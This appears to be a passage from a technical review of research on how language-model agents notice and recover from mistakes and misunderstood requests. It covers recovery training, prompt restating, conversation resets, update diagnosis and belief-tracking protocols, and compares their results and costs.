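Ordinary training prevented few of the failures that followed a pivotal mistake. In on-policy distillation, a model practises tasks while a better-informed copy of it scores every token it writes. This reduced the share of tasks that Qwen3-8B failed from 79% to 56%, but the share it failed after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. Even after training, the right action had a probability below 1% at every pivotal turn the researchers examined. Eight attempts would therefore have less than an 8% chance of including that action even once, and training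 can't reinforce an action the model never takes.

PivotOPD uses a teacher, usually a larger model, to supply the missing actions. The teacher reads a finished run, along with its outcome, and gives better actions for up to five turns. Wherever the student did something else, the teacher also gives a good next action for the resulting situation, such as putting the tomato down. For household tasks, it does this for two turns after each mistake.

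The student doesn't simply memorize the teacher's action. A frozen copy of the student receives the action as a hint and writes out reasoning that leads to it. The student then learns to produce that reasoning and action without the hint. If *c* is the context after the mistake and *h* is the hint, the loss is

recovery loss = *D*(frozen copy given *c* and *h* ‖ student given *c*),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly the student's probabilities match the copy's. It is large when the student almost never writes something that the hinted copy often writes. The student therefore gets a strong training signal even for a recovery it would rarely have found. A separate part of the training teaches it to avoid the original mistake.

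To test the result, He and colleagues replayed the 72 runs up to and including the mistake, then let the model continue. They did this eight times for each model.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 20.3% |
| PivotOPD, avoiding mistakes only | 45.8% |
| PivotOPD, avoiding mistakes and recovering | 72.7% |

The fully trained model recovered about nine times as often as the untrained one. It did better on 60 of the 72 mistakes and worse on none. In one run, the agent had taken a tomato when the task called for an egg. The untrained model put the tomato in the microwave and never found the egg, while the trained model set the tomato aside, took the egg and finished the task. According to the paper's appendix, the fully trained model had no recovery turns in training, but this looks like a misprint, since the last two rows would then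 describe the same method.

Judging from the model that had learned only to avoid mistakes, more than half of the improvement came without any practice at recovery. A model that is better at household chores can presumably finish them from more starting points, including bad ones. All 72 mistakes came from the untrained model, and the mistakes that the trained model still makes may be harder to repair.

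Recovery training had a much smaller effect on overall success. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, adding it to a strong version of the avoidance training raised the average success rate only from 72.5% to 73.7%. In software engineering, the teacher commented only on the final action of each run, so the 3.2-point gain there involved no recovery training.

### What the model would say if told everything at once

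When a user corrects a request, the model may need to rework its whole answer, rather than change an action like the agent holding a tomato. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models for such conversations. In one version, the user reveals a problem piece by piece, as in the test by Laban and colleagues. In the other, the user states the whole problem with some wrong values, then corrects them one at a time.

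They use "contextual inertia" for a model's tendency to carry its earlier reasoning forward whether or not it still applies. When GPT-4o read conversations that ended in a wrong answer, it attributed the error to the earlier replies in roughly 70 to 90% of cases. Li and colleagues got a much lower estimate by blanking the earlier replies, which recovered only about 15% of the lost score. The two measures differ, but an after-the-fact judgment by another model is weaker evidence than an experiment.

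The training relies on the fact that models often solve a problem when they receive all of it at once. Chen, Zhang and colleagues keep only conversations in which the model would have done better that way. They then reward a final reply for resembling what the original model would have written after reading the full request. For a reply with *n* tokens *m*₁, …, *m*ₙ, this "single-turn anchor" reward is

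*R* = [*p*(*m*₁ | full request) × … × *p*(*m*ₙ | full request, *m*₁, …, *m*ₙ₋₁)]^(1/*n*),

where *p* is the original model's probability. Taking the *n*th root prevents long replies from scoring lower merely because they multiply more probabilities together. A two-token reply with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 earns √0.36, or 0.6.

In the snowball problem, a reply that ignores the melting should score poorly, because a model that had read about the melting from the start would seldom write one. Right answers also earn a reward of 1, and the anchor has a much smaller weight, so a wrong answer can't outscore a right one by sounding natural.

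These are the accuracy rates on math problems when the user corrected wrong values.

| Model | Before training | Rewarded for right answers | Anchor reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.3% | 73.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9% | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.4% | 88.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.5% | 62.0% | 64.0% |

Rewarding right answers produced most of the gain here, and the anchor made little difference. The anchor helped more when the problem arrived in pieces, adding 4 to 8 percentage points to the math scores. Although the training data covered only math, Qwen3-4B's score on programming tasks that arrived in pieces also rose, from 37.0% to 55.2%. By contrast, training the four models to imitate correct final answers made three of them less accurate when the user corrected wrong values.

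The anchor reward worked about as well without a check on whether the answers were right. That could make it useful for tasks such as writing a memo, where no answer key exists. But it depends on the model understanding the full request. The robot that put a red block in a red bowl had the whole instruction from the start, so its misreading would have been the anchor, and training would have rewarded it.

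### Imitating past actions less

Wan and colleagues cleared old history and also trained agents to resist copying their own past actions, a tendency they call conversational inertia. At various points in a run, the model proposes one action after reading the full history and another after reading only the last six rounds. If the two differ, training makes the short-history action more likely and the full-history action less likely.

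The method doesn't need a reward or an expert to determine which action is better. It assumes that the short-history action is better because a longer history leads to more imitation. During data collection, the agent always carries out the full-history action, so the training examples come from runs that may already be stuck in a loop, and the model learns to break out of it.

Wan and colleagues changed only 0.4% of Qwen3-8B's parameters this way. The model's average score on the eight agent tasks rose by 4.6 points with the full history, and by 3.6 when the harness also cleared old history periodically. Its extra attention to matching positions in its earlier replies fell by about 11%. Llama 3.1 8B's score barely changed, rising from 59.2 to 59.8 with clearing and falling from 48.3 to 47.9 with the full history.

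For Qwen3-8B, clearing the history helped much more than the training did. Preferring the short-history action can also be a mistake when an early message contains something the agent needs. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that clearing the history carries the same risk, and the robot agents that kept their full history did better than those that lost it.

### Recovery from a misread goal

Most of these methods train a model to recover from wrong steps towards a known goal. The agent with the tomato, for example, could reread its task and see that it needed an egg. In the related *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026), the training tasks involve a misplaced object, a blocked view or a missing object, but the robot's instruction never changes. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that agents operating a computer lack both the tendency and the ability to recover unaided. It defines recovery as returning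 the computer to a state where the same actions would have the same results, which wouldn't help an agent that had misunderstood what the user wanted.

The conversations with corrected values come closer, because an old answer can be wrong under the new request. But the user announces every correction, and it usually changes a number rather than the purpose of the task.

*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers more of what revision requires. It trains a command-line agent to continue from its own failed attempts, with all the files and settings they left behind. A stronger model first demonstrates how to recover. Under its instructions, the stronger model must work out from the original request what would count as success "instead of following the failed attempt's assumptions". It must then decide whether the old approach is still valid and write a new test without reusing the old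 ones. It must also discard or isolate work based on a wrong hypothesis, even if that work looks nearly right.

The agent learns from about 6,000 successful demonstrations, without seeing these detailed instructions. It then practises on its own failures through reinforcement learning. This training raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B on a set of difficult command-line tasks from 20.2% to 34.8%, compared with 28.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent also improved by 6.7 to 12.4 percentage points in three harnesses it hadn't trained with.

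These results don't show how well the agent recovers from a misread goal, because Xie and colleagues count both misunderstood requirements and poor choices of strategy as planning errors. The trained agent recovered from at most 32% of planning errors, and the share for misreadings alone could be higher or lower.

In every recovery exercise, the agent was also told at the start that its previous attempt had failed. It practised abandoning an attempt and building a new one, but didn't have to notice the failure. The final tests included no such warning. Some of the training may have carried over to errors the agent had to find on its own, or the agent may just have made fewer errors.

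### Leaving correct work alone

Training on failures could teach a model to distrust whatever came before, because that was usually wrong in the training examples. Some experiments have found similar side effects. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) reports that robots trained on human corrections made after an error often performed recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. Robots trained on corrections made before the error did this less often.

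A model can also learn a correction too broadly. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026), researchers gave a model a false belief that led it to count list elements up to a limit but leave out any equal to it. Every correction was to include the element equal to the limit. As the model learned this, it began to count too many elements in other lists, possibly because it had learned to include the next element even when that element was above the limit.

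Some evidence suggests that training can also make models more selective about when to turn back. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, GPT-4o rated how closely the final replies followed the ones before them. Before training, the final replies followed good and bad histories about equally closely. Afterwards, they still followed the good ones but departed more from the bad ones. This is encouraging, although similarity between replies doesn't measure how many right answers the model spoiled. In the mazes, reinforcement learning also made models more certain of their next move in corridors, where they had no real choice. That suggests they hadn't simply started turning back everywhere.

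Bui reports both false reversals and successful corrections, but none of the papers on the main 2026 methods does. Chen, Gao et al. didn't test their model on correct first halves. In the conversations with corrected values, every correction was valid, so a model that gave in to any objection would have had an advantage. PivotOPD can treat a good action as a mistake if the teacher would have chosen another one. He et al. argue that such false alarms do little harm, but they didn't measure how often the trained agent abandons a correct plan.

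Mixing correct solutions into the recovery examples may help. Chen, Gao and colleagues' model scored 62.0% on AIME 2024 when trained on 4,000 correct solutions and 6,000 recovery examples, compared with 60.0% when trained on 10,000 recovery examples alone. But neither set was designed to include correct work followed by a mistaken objection, so the training didn't deliberately teach the model to check such an objection and keep its answer.

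## Prompts, resets and outside help

Developers who can't retrain a model can still change its input, and the smallest change is to repeat the task. Laban and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on their four tasks with right-or-wrong answers. In the "recap" condition, the user lists every shard in one final message after the sharded conversation ends, and the model tries again. In the "snowball" condition, the user repeats all the earlier shards each time they reveal a new one.

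| Model | Full | Concat | Sharded | Snowball | Recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

Recap recovered 44% of what GPT-4o-mini had lost and 52% of what GPT-4o had lost. Snowball recovered 31% and 18%.

Recap had an advantage, because it adds one more attempt and a conversation keeps its best score. It still fell well short of "concat", where the model gets the list of requirements with no conversation before it. GPT-4o failed about 41% of its sharded conversations and solved about 43% of those failed cases after the recap. Given only the list, it would have solved at least 78% of them, even if they included all the cases it fails with the list. Restating the task puts all the requirements in one place, which should help the model notice a conflict, but its old answers remain in the context.

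Recap is also hard to use, since a harness can't predict which message will be the user's last. Snowball avoids that problem but makes each message longer than the one before. With six shards of equal length, the user's messages contain 21 shards' worth of text in total instead of six.

### Telling the model to discard its assumptions

Lin and colleagues also instructed the model, after the user's clarification, to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild from the corrected requirement. They call this explicit rollback. In the memo example, the assistant would write a new memo for the postmortem instead of adding root causes to the boardroom draft.

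Rollback raised the success rate from 17.5% to 27.5% and cut residue from 0.100 to zero. But the test was small. The figures fit 40 trials per condition, which would mean successes rose from 7 to 11, and a difference of four could easily be chance. With rollback, 72.5% of attempts still failed, and the judge found no residue in any of them, so rollback fixes at most one of several causes of failure.

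The same study compared four policies for handling an ambiguous request.

| Policy | Committed to a wrong reading | Residue |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Two phases | 0% | 0 |

Under the two-phase policy, the assistant settles what the task is before starting work. It would ask which review the memo is for, wait for the answer, and then write the memo from scratch. Listing assumptions helped less, because the assistant still went ahead with a guess.

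The residue under the ask-first policy is odd, because a model that never committed to a wrong reading should have little to rebuild. Lin and colleagues suggest that asking delays commitment but doesn't make the model rebuild. The judge may instead have counted something milder, such as a mention of the rejected reading.

This comparison may have been even smaller than the rollback test, since the figures fit as few as 10 or 11 responses per policy (27.3% is 3 out of 11). Lin and colleagues don't report success rates for the four policies, so the answers without residue could still have been bad. They describe both tests as small checks on their explanation and don't claim that a prompt solves the problem.

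In another test, an instruction to ask when uncertain made the models ask every time, and the rate of wrong commitments fell from 42.5% to zero. But every request in these tests was ambiguous, so asking was nearly always the right choice. We don't know how often the same instruction would make an assistant ask needless questions when a request was already clear. Lin and colleagues propose asking only about details that would change the answer enough to matter. For the memo, those would include the audience but probably not the font.

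### Summaries that settle open questions

Harnesses often condense a long history. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, this increased residue, even though condensing could help a model drop an old framing.

| What the model worked from | Success | Residue |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 43.2% | 0.177 |
| Summary | 48.7% | 0.228 |
| Single-state ledger | 44.6% | 0.295 |

A single-state ledger is a running record that describes only one current version of the task. If the task is to write a memo and the user hasn't said who will read it, the ledger is likely to contain a guess. Summaries can also make guesses look like facts. Of the summaries that Lin and colleagues examined, 62.5% turned an open question into a settled one.

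This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because only 5% of the summaries contained the wrong reading. Most of the others that lost the ambiguity must have done so without including the wrong answer. Summaries also raised the success rate by 5.5 points, so shortening the history may be worthwhile even if it leaves some extra residue.

Telling models to keep several readings open didn't reliably help either. When Lin and colleagues tried it, residue rose to 1.029. As the number of readings went from one to five, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 4.7% to 19.1%, but Flash's fell from 22.6% to 5.0%. Lin and colleagues conclude that a list of readings helps only if the model also removes those the user has ruled out. Some of the extra residue may have appeared only because the judge counted readings that the model listed as possibilities.

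### Moving to a clean conversation

A more drastic remedy is to abandon the conversation. Laban and colleagues advise stuck users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new chat.

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, automate this by starting afresh when the model suddenly becomes less certain about its next words. For each token in a reply, they calculate the entropy

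*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*),

where *p*(*v*) is the probability of each possible token *v*. Entropy is low when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. If the average entropy rises by more than a set threshold from one reply to the next, the model rewrites the user's messages as a single request. A fresh copy of the model then answers it.

GPT-4o scored 75.6 with these resets, compared with 51.4 in ordinary sharded conversations and 79.2 when it received all the shards as a list. This is an apparent recovery of 87% of the loss. The resets can't have caused all of it, because GPT-4o had only one reset for every 51 shards, or roughly one in every eight or nine conversations. Even if every reset had turned a failure into a success, that would account for only about 12 of the 24 points gained. Khalid and colleagues took the scores for ordinary conversations from the earlier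 study instead of rerunning those conversations, so other differences between the two experiments may explain the rest.

They also compared ways of timing the resets, which is a fairer test. On the Actions task, entropy-based resets raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for resetting every five shards and 4.5 for resetting at random. The entropy-based method also used the fewest resets. Timing therefore seems to matter, although this test had only 50 questions.

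Resets triggered by rising entropy won't catch every error. An assistant that wrongly believes the memo is for the board may stay confident, so nothing would trigger a reset.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model, the mediator, to rewrite the conversation as one complete request, without waiting for a signal to do so. The assistant then answers that request. The mediator follows rules that another model derived from failed conversations. One rule is to take facts only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies.

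| Model | Full | Sharded | Sharded with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered 55 to 62% of the loss. By comparison, an ordinary summary raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only 1.1 points, and a memory system that retrieves facts from earlier turns raised it by 2.9.

In Liu and colleagues' test, the mediator had only the same conversation and some general rules, yet it recovered more than half of the lost performance. Much of the loss must therefore have occurred because facts were scattered through the conversation. Liu and colleagues instead argue that models get lost because users leave out information the model needs.

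Gathering those facts may matter more than removing the old replies. Blanking the model's earlier replies, which leaves the facts scattered, recovered only about 15% of the loss. Recap, which gathers the facts but keeps the replies, recovered about half. The mediator gathers the facts and removes the replies, and it recovered slightly more than recap. This ranking is tentative because the studies used different models and scored the conversations differently.

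A clean start can also discard information the user needs. ERGO rewrites the request using only the user's messages, so if the user had written "The second one is not working" about a list the assistant gave, the new request would leave out the list.

### Finding the misunderstood turn

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a method that tries to remove only the mistaken part of a conversation. Loci treats the conversation as a series of updates, each of which rules out some of what the user might want. Suppose a user who is booking a flight says "Not before 6 p.m.", but the assistant records that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. The assistant later proposes a flight, and the user rejects it. The rejection shows that something is wrong, but not which update caused the problem.

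Loci starts with the flights the user might still want and weights each by how well it fits the recorded updates. Say the assistant has also recorded that the flight must be direct and cost less than $300, and that each update has a 90% chance of being right. In a simple version of the method, a flight's weight is the product of 0.9 for each update it fits and 0.1 for each it conflicts with.

Suppose four flights remain. Two conflict only with the time, one conflicts only with the requirement for a direct flight, and one conflicts with both. Their weights are 0.081, 0.081, 0.081 and 0.009, which add up to 0.252. An update's score is the share of this weight that belongs to flights it rules out:

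time: (0.081 + 0.081 + 0.009) / 0.252 ≈ 0.68

direct flight: (0.081 + 0.009) / 0.252 ≈ 0.36

The price limit scores zero, because all four flights meet it. The scores can add up to more than 1, since more than one update may be wrong.

If the highest score is above an upper threshold, Loci deletes that update without asking. If the score is in the middle range, Loci asks the user to confirm the update. If it is low, the conversation continues unchanged.

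Morosini and colleagues tested this on games of 20 Questions, in which an assistant tries to identify a hidden animal, food, object or place. Llama 3.1 8B played both the assistant and the user, and its mistakes arose naturally. These are the average numbers of extra turns the assistant needed to recover after a first wrong guess.

| Method | Extra turns |
|---|---|
| Start again | 41.8 |
| Check updates with the user, latest first | 20.2 |
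| Check updates with the user, highest Loci score first | 12.0 |
| Delete, check or keep updates according to Loci score | 8.1 |

Depending on the category, the full method needed 46 to 79% fewer extra turns than the best alternative.

Llama was worse at finding its own mistakes. Checking updates in order of their Loci scores took 41% fewer turns than checking them in Llama's suggested order. Morosini and colleagues think the misreadings that caused the errors may also have distorted Llama's diagnosis. The second instance of Gemini that failed to stop the search for Tea may have had a similar problem.

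Starting again doesn't always add many turns. In a test on booking requests, where the researchers had inserted errors, it added 3.2 turns, compared with 2.6 for Loci. Users can quickly repeat a few simple requirements, which is probably also why deleting every suspect update without checking it added even fewer turns in this test.

Loci requires a complete list of what the user might want, and it assumes that the user's goal stays the same. A developer can list flights, but listing every possible purpose of a memo would be much harder. The method also starts only after a visible failure, such as a user rejecting a proposal. It helps an assistant drop the faulty part of a framing and keep the rest, but it doesn't help the assistant notice the error.

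### Undoing an agent's work

Starting a new conversation may not be enough to reset an agent, because its mistakes can remain in files and databases, as they did in the tests by Pakhomov and colleagues. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore compares three ways to proceed after an evaluator rejects an agent's work. The agent can continue from its current state, start again with a record of its earlier attempts, or restore both its context and its files to an earlier checkpoint.

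*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets the agent decide when to return to an earlier state. The agent has a rollback tool and is instructed to use it when, for example, its approach rests on an assumption it now believes is wrong. After rolling back, it keeps a lesson about the mistake. The lesson matters because a model that forgets a failure may repeat it, as Gumaan's small models did when the failed calls disappeared from their context.

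*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives a simple model of why going back can help. Suppose each of *T* tool calls fails with probability ε₀ in a clean context and with a higher probability, ε₁, after a failed attempt. The chance of completing all the calls is (1 − ε₀)^*T* in a clean context and (1 − ε₁)^*T* after a failed attempt. With ten calls and invented error rates of 2% and 5%, those chances are 82% and 60%. But *When History Is Multimodal* (2026) points out that discarding history also removes evidence that the agent may need to combine with later findings.

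The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) is more selective. It starts from a memory that someone has already identified as faulty and traces the claims, plans and actions that may have depended on it. It keeps those with independent support and reruns the affected steps that matter to the answer. This is close to what rebuilding requires, but some actions, such as sending the memo, can't be undone.

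### Recording beliefs and testing them

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which makes an agent record its hypotheses, tests and changes of belief. Each hypothesis has an entry with a prediction, a probability and a history of the evidence. The agent can change the probability only by attaching new evidence. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only if the probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if the probability is at most 0.2. It shelves hypotheses that it can't test further.

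GPT-5.5 answered questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours. In one case, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, lowered this to 0.14 after seeing contrary evidence, and looked for another explanation.

An agent using the protocol recorded a change of belief in the step after new evidence 78% of the time, whereas the study's planning agent never recorded one. Much of this difference is due to the protocol's design, which requires the agent to state a new probability whenever it attaches evidence. The study doesn't show that the protocol made the agent's conclusions more accurate.

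The agent also never overturned a hypothesis to which it had initially assigned a probability above 0.7. It may have been right every time, or it may not have tested these hypotheses hard enough. This matters because a wrong task framing can also seem very likely at first. Weaker models used the protocol less. GPT-5.4-mini left an average of 36% of its hypotheses unresolved, and in one of three runs GPT-4.1 did calculations but never attached the results as evidence.

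In *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an agent revises its model of the environment when its predictions fail. The agent stores rules about what an action will do under certain conditions. When a result contradicts a prediction, the agent proposes new rules and tests them against later events or through experiments. A rule can guide the agent's decisions only after it has support from separate episodes and tests, and later counterexamples can narrow or retire it. Requiring that support might have stopped Opus 4.7 from treating its theory about teleporting as a rule after one lucky win.

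In one household task, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 had to cool a mug. Without learned rules, it tried to use the fridge from across the kitchen, nothing happened, and it used up its 50 decisions without recovering. With EvoBelief, the agent had already learned from cooling bread and lettuce that it must stand at the open fridge, and it finished the task in ten decisions. Across 134 household tasks, learned rules raised Haiku's success rate from 42.5% to 66.4% and GPT-5.4's from 44.8% to 76.1%.

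Another test requires the agent to drop a rule that used to be right. The agent has to unlock a door in each of 40 episodes, and after the 20th a different key opens it, but the agent isn't told. In one version, EvoBelief succeeded in 78.3% of episodes before the switch and 81.7% after it. When its predictions failed, it dropped the old rule and ran new experiments. The same agent without learned rules almost never succeeded in either half, so its results reveal little about how well an ordinary agent would adapt.

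EvoBelief's rules describe how the environment responds, not what the user wants. The robot that put a red block in a red bowl could have predicted the result of its action perfectly, leaving EvoBelief with nothing to correct. To catch a misread goal this way, an agent would also have to predict the user's reaction and compare it with the actual one.

### Comparing the costs

These methods help with different steps of revision and have different costs.

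| Method | Step it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the task | Noticing | Longer messages |
| Explicit rollback | Abandoning and rebuilding | Possible loss of good work |
| Two-phase policy | Avoids the need for revision | Questions to the user |
| Clean conversation | Abandoning | Extra model calls and lost replies |
| Loci | Abandoning only the faulty part | Some questions to the user |
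| Returning to a checkpoint | Abandoning and rebuilding | Work done since the checkpoint |
| Hypothesis Evolution Protocol | Noticing | Extra steps to record evidence |
| EvoBelief | Noticing and abandoning beliefs about the environment | Actions spent on experiments |

The extra computation can be modest. ERGO makes two extra model calls for each reset. EvoBelief's experiments use up some of the actions allowed for a task, but on the household tasks the agent still needed fewer decisions overall because it repeated fewer failed procedures.

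Several of the methods rely on someone else to notice the error. In the rollback test, the user had just corrected the model, and in *AgentRewind*, an evaluator rejects the work. Other agents can also catch errors, as when they talked Gemini out of its belief in a hostile adversary, but they can spread mistakes too.

Asking the user early often takes less effort than any repair. Suppose the right memo is worth 100, the wrong one is worth nothing, and having to answer a question reduces the value to the user by 5. If *p* is the probability that the assistant's framing is wrong, writing the memo at once is worth 100(1 − *p*) on average and asking first is worth 95, so asking is better whenever *p* is above 5%. The assistant that is 80% sure its memo is for the board should ask, but an overconfident one that puts its certainty at 99% will go ahead without asking.
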